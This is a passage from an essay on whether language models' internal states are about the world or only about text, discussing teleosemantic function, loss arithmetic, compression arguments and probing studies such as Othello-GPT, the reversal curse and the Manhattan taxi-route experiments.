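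One difficulty for the proposal is that developers don't know what most of a network's components do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The proposal's defense is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater partly because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. On this view, a component of a network likewise has a function if it contributes to whatever people use the whole system for. If its function is to carry information about capitals and it fails to, it misrepresents them.

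Deployment functions suit researchers who examine networks to predict failures. They want to know how a component affects the model's present work and may care little about its role in training. But defining content by deployment functions makes it depend on the model's users. Suppose one company uses a base model to answer geography questions and another uses an identical copy to estimate how natural a sentence sounds. A state that helps with both jobs could be about the city of Warsaw in the first company's copy and about the word "Warsaw" in the second's. Like other functions that depend on people outside the model, deployment functions can't establish intrinsic meaning.

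Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, also separate training from use. They describe next-token prediction as a way for a model to acquire a language, and argue that it implies nothing about how the model then uses that language. This is a good reply to people who infer from the training objective that a model must lack some ability. It has less force against a theory on which a state gets its function from the history of how it was acquired.

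### What the loss rewards when most sentences are false

The premise about reinforcement can be checked with some arithmetic. Many people believe that the colour of a bullfighter's cape enrages the bull, but what actually provokes it is the movement. Suppose that 70 per cent of the sentences on this point in a corpus end in "colour" and 30 per cent in "movement", and that nothing else in the text helps to predict which word comes next. With natural logarithms, a model whose probabilities match the corpus has an expected loss of

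−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611

A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the truth and 0.01 to the falsehood has an expected loss of

−0.3 ln 0.99 − 0.7 ln 0.01 ≈ 3.227

This is more than five times as high, so training would push the second model away from the truth, though not all the way to the popular belief. Giving "colour" a probability of 0.99 produces an expected loss of about 1.389, because the model then does very badly on the 30 per cent of sentences that are true. The loss is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

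The premise about reinforcement therefore seems correct. The calculation depends on how bulls behave only through what people have written about them. But it concerns only the model's output probabilities, and it assumes that the context gives no clue about who is writing, when real text gives many. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that tracking the truth is useful for prediction in many contexts, and that we should therefore treat the idea that models represent whether sentences are true as a "live hypothesis". A model might need to track the truth even if it often has to predict something other than the truth.

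### Hidden causes and compression

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case that pretraining can produce world-involving functions. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are broader things it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately. They agree that the standard for predicting tokens well lies within language. The distinction alone does not show that a base model has any ultimate functions, since almost any process can be described as achieving something broader. A base model has them only if training retained certain states because they did more than match words.

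Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training to favour internal states that track the hidden causes of text, which statisticians call latent variables, mainly because people can describe one situation in many ways. A network could memorise the sequences of words in its training text, or it could represent the situations behind them. Suppose a corpus names the capitals of 200 countries using 50 different phrasings. Memorising each combination would take 10,000 entries, while storing the capitals and phrasings separately would take 250. A network with a limited number of weights will usually predict better if it uses them economically, so training should favour the second approach.

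The saving is real, but they describe it too generally. They write that there are far more ways of expressing states of the world than there are states of the world. This is plausible for facts that writers often repeat, like the capital of Poland, but false of the world in full detail, since no corpus describes the position of every grain of sand on a beach. The saving comes from tracking situations at the level of detail that people write about, and a network gains nothing by tracking differences that never affect the text.

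They also draw on a connection between prediction and compression. An efficient code gives short codes to likely tokens and longer ones to unlikely tokens, so that a token with probability p takes up about

−log₂ p bits

If a model gives "Poland" a probability of 0.25, the word compresses to 2 bits, and at a probability of 0.9 it compresses to about 0.15. Adding these lengths over a text gives the size of the compressed file, which is the loss in different units. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimising the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient compression. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that if a structured part of the world generated the text, the most efficient compression will divide the problem into parts that correspond to the causes of the text.

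The equivalence does not establish this further claim. It implies that any state that lowers the loss also shortens the file, whether or not the state tracks a cause. A variable for the genre of a text might save more bits than a variable for any fact about Poland. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the most efficient compression, and a state can acquire a function only from what training retained. Gomes and Shyam report a study by Tseng and colleagues, who used databases of English and Chinese words and found that language models compressed pairs of words better when the pairs were correctly matched for meaning. This is evidence that meaningful relations help with compression. But a relation such as the one between "boat" and "vessel" could help either because of what boats are or because of how people use the two words.

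The information bottleneck principle of Tishby and Zaslavsky, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite, gives their critics some support. According to this principle, a network learns to compress its input as far as possible while keeping the information that matters for its output, which for a base model is a prediction about the next token. Suppose again that Poland moves its capital, but this time in secret, so that nobody ever writes about it. The text is the same whether or not the move takes place, so an ideally compressed state would be the same too. Such a state keeps information about the world only where the world affects the text, though that still includes a very large part of what people care about.

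In their 2025 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can produce world-involving functions "in limited domains", and give the example of a network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves. Games have a fixed set of pieces and positions and exact rules about what may follow, whereas ordinary text has few rigid rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the objection that the rules of a game are just more grammar, arguing that pieces and positions are not parts of a language. In the version published in February 2026, they argue that models can meet both conditions for referential grounding without images or bodies, but in their post about it they say they make the claim about text prediction alone "more tentatively". Their more straightforward argument is based on fine-tuning.

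### Whether a means can be about more than its end

Suppose a base model has a state that tracks capitals, and training produced it because it makes prediction easier. Someone who accepts the third premise could still insist that the state's only function is to help predict words, on the grounds that a state useful only for prediction can't have any further function.

A trait that was selected because it serves some end can have functions that concern other things. Natural selection retains traits because they help animals leave descendants, but a kidney has the function of filtering blood, and an alarm that makes an animal run for cover has the function of responding to predators. These are means to reproduction. If a means could only have functions that concerned its end, teleosemantics would assign no state in any animal a content about food or predators, and the theory would fail for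 animals, whether or not anyone applied it to networks.

A critic can replace the principle with a more careful one. Predators affect whether an animal survives, whereas capitals affect the loss only through the text. Once a developer has fixed the corpus, the facts make no further difference to training. If every country moved its capital on the day training began, the final weights would be the same.

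Something similar is also true of animals. Food affects survival only through its effects on the body. If those effects stayed the same, it would not matter to a frog's survival whether it had eaten a fly or something else. We still mention food when we explain why frogs have the states they do, because food normally produces those effects. By the same reasoning, one could mention capitals when explaining why a model has a certain state, because capitals normally lead people to write the sentences they do.

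The frog and the model still differ in one respect. The frog's state causes a tongue movement, which succeeds only if it reaches the insect. The model's state causes it to predict a sentence that people wrote because of a fact about Warsaw. That prediction succeeds if it matches the sentence, so the model never has to interact with Warsaw itself. This difference could be decisive for the many theories of content that give a central place to guiding action.

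A gambler's thoughts can also succeed without affecting what they are about. If a bookmaker pays out on the football results printed in tomorrow's newspaper, even if they are wrong, the gambler has to predict what the newspaper will print. The best way to do that is to study the teams and work out who will probably win. If the gambler thinks the home side will win, but they lose and the newspaper mistakenly prints that they won, the gambler wins the bet with a false thought. The thought is about football, even though the gambler uses it to predict what the newspaper will print.

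The comparison shows that a means can be about the world even when the end is only about text, so the premise about means and ends is false as stated. But it doesn't explain how a network could acquire such a means. The gambler could think about football before making any bets, whereas a base model starts with random weights, so whatever its states are about must come from training. The reply to the premise therefore establishes only a possibility. Williams likewise leaves open whether a base model works out the real capital in order to produce probable text.

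### The fact or what reliable sources say

If training favours states that track the hidden causes of text, it matters which causes those are. The hidden causes of a sentence about the capital of Poland include the capital itself and several factors that come between it and the sentence, such as the writer's beliefs, the sources the writer used and the kind of document the writer was producing.

The bull example gave the model no information about its sources. Suppose instead that a corpus deals with many questions, each with two possible answers that are equally likely to be true. Half of the sentences come from sources that are always right, and the other half from sources that are right only 20 per cent of the time. The average loss on the word that gives the answer then depends on what the model's states track:

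| What the states track | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Neither the fact nor the kind of source | 0.693 |
| Only the kind of source | 0.693 |
| Only the fact | 0.673 |
| Both | 0.250 |

A model that tracks only the fact should give the truth a probability of 0.6, since 60 per cent of all the sentences are true. Its expected loss is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

A model that tracks both can predict the reliable sources perfectly. For the unreliable sources it should give the truth a probability of 0.2, which produces a loss of about 0.500, so its average loss over the two kinds of source is about 0.250.

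Tracking the fact alone lowers the loss by only 0.020, and tracking the source alone does not lower it, but tracking both lowers it by 0.443. Tracking the fact helps even when the source is unreliable, because a model can predict a falsehood more confidently if its state distinguishes the falsehood from the truth. The hidden-cause argument can therefore hold even when a corpus contains false sentences, because training can still favour a state that tracks the truth if the context indicates which writers are likely to be wrong.

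In this example the reliable sources are never wrong, so the losses would be exactly the same whether the useful state tracked the fact or what those sources say. Suppose instead that the reliable sources are wrong about 5 per cent of the questions, and that they all make the same mistakes because they copy from one another. The unreliable sources still give the true answer 20 per cent of the time. A model that tracks the facts and the kind of source now has an average loss of about 0.349, while a model that tracks the kind of source and the reliable sources' shared account has an average loss of about 0.270. Training would therefore favour tracking the shared account over tracking the truth. The second model does slightly worse on the unreliable sources, with a loss of 0.539 instead of 0.500, but it predicts the reliable ones perfectly, where the first model has a loss of 0.199.

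The result changes if the reliable sources make their mistakes independently. Each source is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but different sources are wrong about different questions, so there are no shared mistakes for a state to track. The common cause of the sentences is then the fact itself, and most of the sources will give the true answer. A model can do no better than to track the fact and the kind of source, unless it can detect individual mistakes.

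Real corpora contain both kinds of error. Laboratories that measure uranium enrichment separately will mostly make independent mistakes, whereas websites that repeat the story about bulls all make the same one. The hidden-cause argument is therefore strongest where many people have recorded their own observations, and weakest where they have repeated a single report. It is also strong for games, because every legal list of moves depends on the same rules and nobody has to rely on an earlier account of the board.

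Even with independent errors, a critic can point out that tracking the fact helped only because people wrote it down. If the test that favoured food as the content of the frog's state also applies to a base model, then the model's state was worth keeping because it tracked what people write, and the fact merely correlates with that. Millikan's emphasis on what later processes need supports the same conclusion, since the later layers can do their job if the state fits the text, whether or not it fits the world.

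Defenders of the hidden-cause argument can reply that the test depends on how much one is trying to explain. What people write explains why the state helped with a particular sentence, but it explains less well why the same state helped with thousands of sentences by writers who had never read each other. Those writers agreed because they lived in the same world. Shea's theory seems to favour this reply, since it holds that content depends on what explains a system's success across a range of conditions. But Shea also requires the explanation to fit the outcome the system was trained to produce, which for a base model is still probable text.

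Neither side has a decisive argument here, but words and facts may not be the only options. A model's states could also track an account that many writers share. Such an account consists of what people believe, or at least are prepared to assert, and beliefs are outside the text. A state with the function of tracking it would therefore be connected to the world, although it would be about people's views of uranium rather than uranium itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* assigns contents about human beliefs to models only after fine-tuning, but the example with shared errors suggests that pretraining could already favour states with such contents.

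The contents might also fail to match any phrase that people would naturally use. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model with an unfamiliar training history could have such "alien" contents. For example, a state might track something like the place that careful writers treat as a country's seat of government, which mixes geography with habits of writing. Saying that the state is about either the city or the word would then misdescribe what the model learned in training.

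### Learning from examples in a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière also look for functions that a base model might acquire while it processes a single text. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a model can often complete a new example correctly without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute this ability to the variety in the training text. To predict a large corpus, a network has to handle many implicit tasks, from completing lists to recalling facts, so it learns to adapt quickly to new ones. Training is an outer loop that adjusts the weights, and in-context learning is an inner loop in which the trained network adapts its activations to the task at hand.

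Coelho Mollo and Millière cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found that transformers trained to predict sequences can develop a form of gradient-based optimisation within their ordinary processing. On this account, the network constructs an internal objective from the examples in the prompt, then adjusts its activations to meet it. If the task concerns the world, the objective may too, and the process would select activations that help to meet it. For example, Patel and Pavlick prompted models to match colour words with numerical colour codes, which Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a world-involving function because the right answer depends on what the colours are like.

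However, the examples in a prompt may leave the task open. For example, a prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then name Australia. The answer is Canberra if the task is to give the capital, but Sydney if it is to give the largest city. Adding Turkey and Ankara would rule out the largest city, but the task could still be to give whatever an encyclopedia lists as the capital. More pairs of countries and capitals would not distinguish that task from giving the real capital, as long as the encyclopedia was right about all of them.

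Patel and Pavlick's own results make the difficulty worse. GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds, where the right answers were false by ordinary standards, as in the original ones. The standard for a right answer therefore came from the prompt, and it matched the world when the prompt did.

Cojocariu regards in-context learning as even more clearly confined to language than the rest of training, and the criticism is persuasive on this point. In-context learning also lacks a history of reinforcement. A prompt supplies examples with their answers, but usually nothing happens to the model after it gives its own answer, so success at the task doesn't reinforce its activations. The weights that make the adaptation possible persisted because they lowered the loss during pretraining, which leaves the earlier question of whether such weights can give a state a function about the world.

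A prompt could supply more than this if it kept receiving new measurements of the world. Suppose a program feeds a base model a thermometer's reading every minute, and the model predicts each reading before it arrives. If the model adjusts its activations in response to its errors, those that fit the weather will tend to last and the others will change. This is much more like an animal learning from feedback, and the text doesn't depend on a writer's beliefs about the temperature. But the model would still be predicting what the thermometer displays. If the thermometer consistently read two degrees too high, the best predictions would too, and one could again ask whether the states that produced them were about the weather or about the readings.

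## Experiments on whether prediction builds states that track a hidden situation

If pretraining favours internal states that track the hidden causes of text, researchers should be able to find such states in models trained on text from a situation that the researchers know completely. They usually use a probe to read the hidden situation from a model's internal states, then change those states and check whether the model's predictions change to match.

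### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the squares played doesn't record these changes, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal has to work out the current state of the board from the list.

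Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on such lists alone, starting from random weights. Its 60 tokens stood for the squares that are empty at the start of a game. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from roughly 110,000 championship games between people. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and about 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

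They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 26 per cent in the untrained network. The probe could not have worked out the board by itself, or it would have succeeded with the untrained network too.

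To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal sequence of moves could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

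The results on impossible boards suggest that the network represents the squares separately and combines them to find the legal moves. If the activations only summarised the list of moves, the intervention would have to swap in the summary of a different game, but no game leads to these boards.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for the same disc alternates from turn to turn. Linear probes for this property were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for probes that classified discs as black or white. Interventions also became simpler, since adding one vector at each layer was enough to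 change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per case, or to remove the disc, with 0.02.

This code suits the task because the legal moves depend on whose discs are where, not on their colours. The text also cannot determine the colours, since the lists of moves would be exactly the same if white moved first and every disc had the opposite colour. This is a small, real instance of the permutation argument, and swapping the colours happens to leave the network's code unchanged.

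The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. The network could use shortcuts late in the game, because most of the few empty squares may be legal moves. But changing the board in its activations still changed its predictions in these late positions, with only 0.112 errors per case. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for the same task.

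In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding beyond one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

### How far a game resembles ordinary text

Othello-GPT is strong evidence that prediction alone can produce states that track a situation the text never describes. It is less clear whether the result carries over to a base model trained on ordinary text, because games differ from most other subjects in a few relevant ways.

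One difference between game records and ordinary text is that a complete list of moves determines the board. The board is hidden only in that the text never shows it, and a short program could calculate it from the tokens. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a property of the preceding text. By contrast, no program could calculate "Warsaw" from the words "The capital of Poland is" alone, so a network must have learned that fact from other documents. Unlike a list of legal moves, ordinary text also contains plenty of lies, mistakes and fiction.

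The 20 million random games also involved no physical board or discs, but the program that generated them had to keep a record of the position to know which moves were legal. This record was a real cause of the text, like the hidden switch in the program that printed invented words. The network's states could be about positions in a game, much as a blindfold player's thoughts are, but they have no connection to any particular wooden board.

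The championship games are more like ordinary text, because people chose the moves for reasons that don't appear in the list. For the network trained on these games, the probe's error rate was 9.4 per cent at best, more than five times the rate for random games. That network also had far less training data, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the way people play.

### Beakers, keys and chests

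In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for similar states in models that process English. If a chest in a story contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is then empty, although no sentence states this. A model that tracks the chest's contents should represent it as empty.

The researchers studied BART and T5, two models that learn by restoring missing parts of a text. They used two kinds of description:

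- In Alchemy, the text first lists the contents of several beakers, and people's written instructions then describe draining, pouring and mixing them.
- In TextWorld, a text-based game, a player explores rooms and handles objects such as keys, doors and chests.

They fine-tuned both models on these texts and trained linear probes to identify which statements about each object were true at the end. With T5, the probe got every fact about an object right for 96.9 per cent of objects in TextWorld and 75.5 per cent in Alchemy. It got the whole situation right in only 53.8 per cent of cases in TextWorld and 14.3 per cent in Alchemy. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would give the right answer for 74.1 per cent of objects in TextWorld and 62.7 per cent in Alchemy, so the probe's advantage in Alchemy was modest.

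Most of this ability came from pretraining. T5 reached 94.3 and 74.1 per cent without fine-tuning on the two kinds of text, while networks fine-tuned without pretraining reached at most 81.2 and 62.8 per cent.

The intervention used two Alchemy texts that began by describing the same beakers. One then described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. In these models, the vectors for earlier words can depend on later ones, so the vectors for a beaker's opening description reflected whether it was now empty. Li, Nye and Andreas took the vectors for the second beaker's description from the text in which it was emptied and used them to replace the corresponding vectors from the other text. This produced a combination that had not come from any actual text, in which both beakers should be empty. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per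 cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts.

These states track a situation that exists only in the description. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a reactor has shut down, a similar state would presumably record the reactor as shut down, which matches the report but is false of the reactor. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model keeps something like a record of each object within one text and updates it after later events, but not the broader claim that these records are about the world. In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was mostly in the words that described that beaker. The records were less separate in TextWorld, where a probe could read an object's properties almost as well from mentions of a different object.

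### Learning about one person from many documents

A base model stores its lasting knowledge of a person or city in its weights, and usually has to combine it from many documents that use different names and phrases. *LMEnt*, by Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025), makes it possible to follow this process. They labelled about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. In an article about an American football player, for instance, the labels show whether "Buffalo" means the team or the city, and link the phrase "the team" to the Buffalo team. They trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on this text and saved thousands of intermediate versions.

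To study learning, Gottesman and colleagues tested one of the largest models every 20,000 steps with questions such as which network a television programme airs on. They counted a fact as learned if the model began to correctly answer a question linking two entities, and as forgotten if it later stopped. The model learned a great deal in the first 20,000 steps, but it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training. Facts that had appeared more often in the latest stretch of text were more likely to be learned, but also more likely to be forgotten. Learning outpaced forgetting, so the model still made its largest net gains on frequent facts. The researchers have no explanation for the forgetting.

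They also found that the number of passages mentioning both entities predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one. This fits both a model that learns separate pairs of names and a model that keeps one record for each entity, because even the second would need text about the programme's network before it could add the network to the programme's record.

The reversal curse is more direct evidence. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". There were 30 versions of each fact, but for some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The model's accuracy depended almost entirely on the order of the question:

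| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description that had always followed the name in training, it gave the right name no higher probability than another celebrity's. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers are more cautious about this result because they didn't know what text GPT-4 had learned from. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

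The loss explains part of this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B after A, but does not directly reinforce predicting A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that more text does not fully solve the problem, because most facts are rare. Their remedy was to train on the text backwards as well, keeping names intact.

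Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that an ordinary transformer can learn to reverse facts if each person has a single dedicated vector instead of a name made of tokens. These networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 when the right answer always ranks first. Wang and Sun suggest that with ordinary names, a network forms one representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it predicts the name, but fails to connect them. They also suggest that when names share tokens, learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another.

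The reversal curse is less absolute than it first seemed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These sentences contain no information about Alice's husband, yet they raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent. They do, however, require the model to predict the word "Alice" and not just receive it as input.

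A model can also pass the test without forming one representation of the fact that serves both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in masked names, which lets them learn a fact in both directions. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to 86.4 per cent for BERT and 45 per cent for Gemma, a next-token model. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never masked the name that the reversed question asked for. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were still far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, although the two might be connected in a more complicated way.

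These findings count against a strong version of the argument from compression. Storing a fact once and using it in both directions would save space, but models trained by gradient descent do not always learn to do this. The findings are weaker evidence against reference. Ancient astronomers who took the morning star and the evening star for different objects had two separate bodies of knowledge, both about Venus. A model could likewise have two disconnected states about Daphne Barrington, if she existed. But the more scattered a model's states are, the harder it is to explain each one's usefulness by a single thing in the world rather than by a particular pattern of words.

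### Words for a scene and words in speech

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tried to observe grounding as it develops in models they trained from scratch. They used CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. Transcribers often note what is happening, such as a child taking a book from their mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in these notes and one for its use in speech, so at the start of training nothing in the model linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

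The researchers then tested 100 common nouns with new prompts. In one prompt, for example, a note might say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how much more probable "book" was as the child's next word when the note mentioned a book than when it mentioned another object, such as a toy. Transformers learned to use the matching note, and so did Mamba-2, a newer kind of network that works differently. LSTMs, an older kind, hardly did.

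The obvious explanation for the benefit of the matching note is that the two tokens for a word often occur close together. To test this, Wu and colleagues counted the 512-token training passages that contained both tokens, and calculated how well these counts predicted the benefit for each noun. The counts became more predictive early in training, but then became less predictive while the benefit continued to grow. The counts therefore can't fully explain the benefit. But they ignore word order and context, which the network can also use, so this test doesn't rule out an explanation based on subtler statistics.

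The researchers also identified components, called attention heads, that carry information from the note to the place where the network predicts the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads raised the average surprisal of the right word, −log p, from 4.77 to 5.62. With natural logarithms, its probability fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference.

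These results are good evidence about how the network connects tokens, but the "environment" in this experiment is a transcriber's written description, so the network has learned a connection between two sets of words. Of the five notions of grounding, this is relational grounding, not referential grounding. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is natural to view the experiment as a study of how symbols bind to one another. They found a smaller effect of the same kind when they replaced the descriptions with features from photographs, but a model trained that way no longer learns from text alone.

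### Good directions from an incoherent map

So far, success at prediction has gone together with fairly accurate tracking of the hidden situation, but a program can predict well without tracking it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will nearly always suggest a legal move, although it keeps no record of the board. They argue that legal predictions are therefore weak evidence of an accurate model of the domain.

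Researchers trained transformers to predict the next direction in taxi journeys through Manhattan, such as north or east, given the start and the destination. The hidden situation was the street map, with 4,580 intersections. One set of journeys followed the shortest route, another followed the shortest route after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third wandered at random. The networks did very well by the usual tests. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal states.

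Vafa and colleagues then added stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should recognise continuations that are possible from one but not the other. A score of 1 would be perfect:

| Training journeys | Probe finds the intersection | Treats the same place alike | Recognises what differs between places |
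|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with changed lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Even when a probe could identify the right intersection 99% of the time, the network's predictions treated it inconsistently half the time. A map reconstructed from this network's directions contained impossible streets and needed flyovers. Adding mistakes at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to Manhattan's, so occasional mistakes can't explain the result.

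The inconsistency also had practical effects. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random valid ones, its success rate fell to 69 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

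The same researchers found the same contrast in Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on the strict tests, while the version trained on championship games did badly. Accurate prediction may itself cause part of this difference. Experts avoid many legal moves, and the way two players reached a position may reveal how skilled they are. A perfect predictor of expert games should therefore not make exactly the same predictions after two different routes to the same position. However, the championship version also produced illegal moves as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, and accurate prediction of expert play does not account for that failure.

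General language models were inconsistent too. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. This shows that a model can answer correctly without tracking the situation consistently, though GPT-4 is now old, so its score is little evidence about current models.

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests which cases a network treats as similar by giving it a small amount of data on a new task and observing how it extrapolates. If a network that has learned about planetary orbits uses Newtonian forces, it should readily extend a few examples of those forces to new cases. In Othello, the networks tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves, which contains less information than the full position. Transformers had also failed to learn Newton's account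 from the same kind of planetary data, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that a few general changes can fix this. For example, a network that sees only a short stretch of an orbit learns the local forces, while one that sees a long stretch learns the orbit's overall geometry, as Kepler described it. The same hidden cause can therefore lead to different internal models that all predict the data.

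### Which distinctions training preserves

Dalla Riva offers a theory that helps to explain these mixed results. It starts from a set of possible world states, each of which gives the next token certain probabilities in each context. A model's encoding may keep two world states apart or merge them into one. Dalla Riva proves that the lowest loss available with a given encoding is

lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + cost of merging

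Here Y is the next token, C is the context and W is the world state. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the exact world state. The second term is an average of Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how much the predictions for the merged states differ.

In the example of the hidden switch, treating the switch's two positions as the same raises the average loss on the word after "ka" by 0.368. If one prediction in 100 depends on the switch, the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.004. Any pressure towards a simpler network would therefore tend to remove this distinction before more useful ones.

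Merging states does not worsen prediction exactly when the merged states give the same probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training. Dalla Riva calls an encoding that merges only such states ecologically veridical. It may ignore differences that never affect the training text, such as a secret move of Poland's capital, but it has to preserve every difference that does.

The theory fits the taxi experiments fairly well. Shortest routes never show what a driver can do after a wrong turn, so a network can ignore those situations without increasing its training loss. Random routes include many such turns, and the network trained on them handled detours much better. The theory also predicts that a model with the lowest possible training loss can still fail at a task if the task requires a distinction that was never needed to predict the training text.

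This theorem describes the best possible encodings, not the ones gradient descent finds, and Dalla Riva tested it mainly with finite examples and very small networks. It also does not settle the dispute about words and facts, because its world states can include what people believe and write as well as physical facts.

### What changing an internal state can reveal

A probe can find information that a network hardly uses, as the taxi experiments suggest. An intervention is better evidence because it tests what later layers do with a state. The Othello and Alchemy interventions are particularly convincing because the researchers predicted specific changes in advance and created situations that no text in the experiment could have produced. The networks responded as if the board had been altered or the beaker were empty, though this leaves open what the altered states are about.

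But two descriptions of a state can predict the same response to every intervention. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, explains why this happens in games. Positions that allow exactly the same sequences of future moves count as one state, and positions that differ in any way that matters to the rules allow different sequences. Each state therefore corresponds to exactly one set of legal continuations. For a network that only predicts legal moves, a description of the board, such as "this square is black", can amount to the same thing as a description of the text, such as "these strings of tokens may come next".

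One possible test is to check whether a network's activations encode the colours of discs that can no longer affect any legal move. A network that represents the complete board would encode these colours, but one that tracks only possible continuations would not need to. Finding the colours would be evidence that the network represents the complete board, although it might encode them only because treating all discs alike is simpler.

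Teleosemantics also requires evidence from training. Wu and colleagues came closer to providing it by repeating their intervention on earlier versions of the network. Switching off the heads they had identified made no difference after 500 training steps, but it raised surprisal by 0.13 after 5,000 steps and by 0.85 after 20,000. This is some evidence that training strengthened these heads because they improved prediction.

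Even a complete record of this kind would not show when a state is mistaken. Suppose a researcher changes Othello-GPT's activations so that one disc appears to belong to the other player, and the network then predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. Nanda and colleagues scored such predictions against the altered board and found almost no errors. Many of the same predictions would be errors if scored against the actual game. The altered state misrepresents the game only if it was supposed to match the game in progress, and the intervention does not establish that it was.

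## What human ratings, images and action add to training on text

Whether an altered board state is mistaken depends on what training gave it the function of tracking. Pretraining leaves this unclear because it scores every prediction against text. Developers usually follow it with training that scores answers in other ways, such as by people's ratings or the results of running a program. They also train some models on images and robot movements. If any of these methods gives a model's states a clearer standard of correctness, comparing that method with pretraining should show what pretraining lacks.

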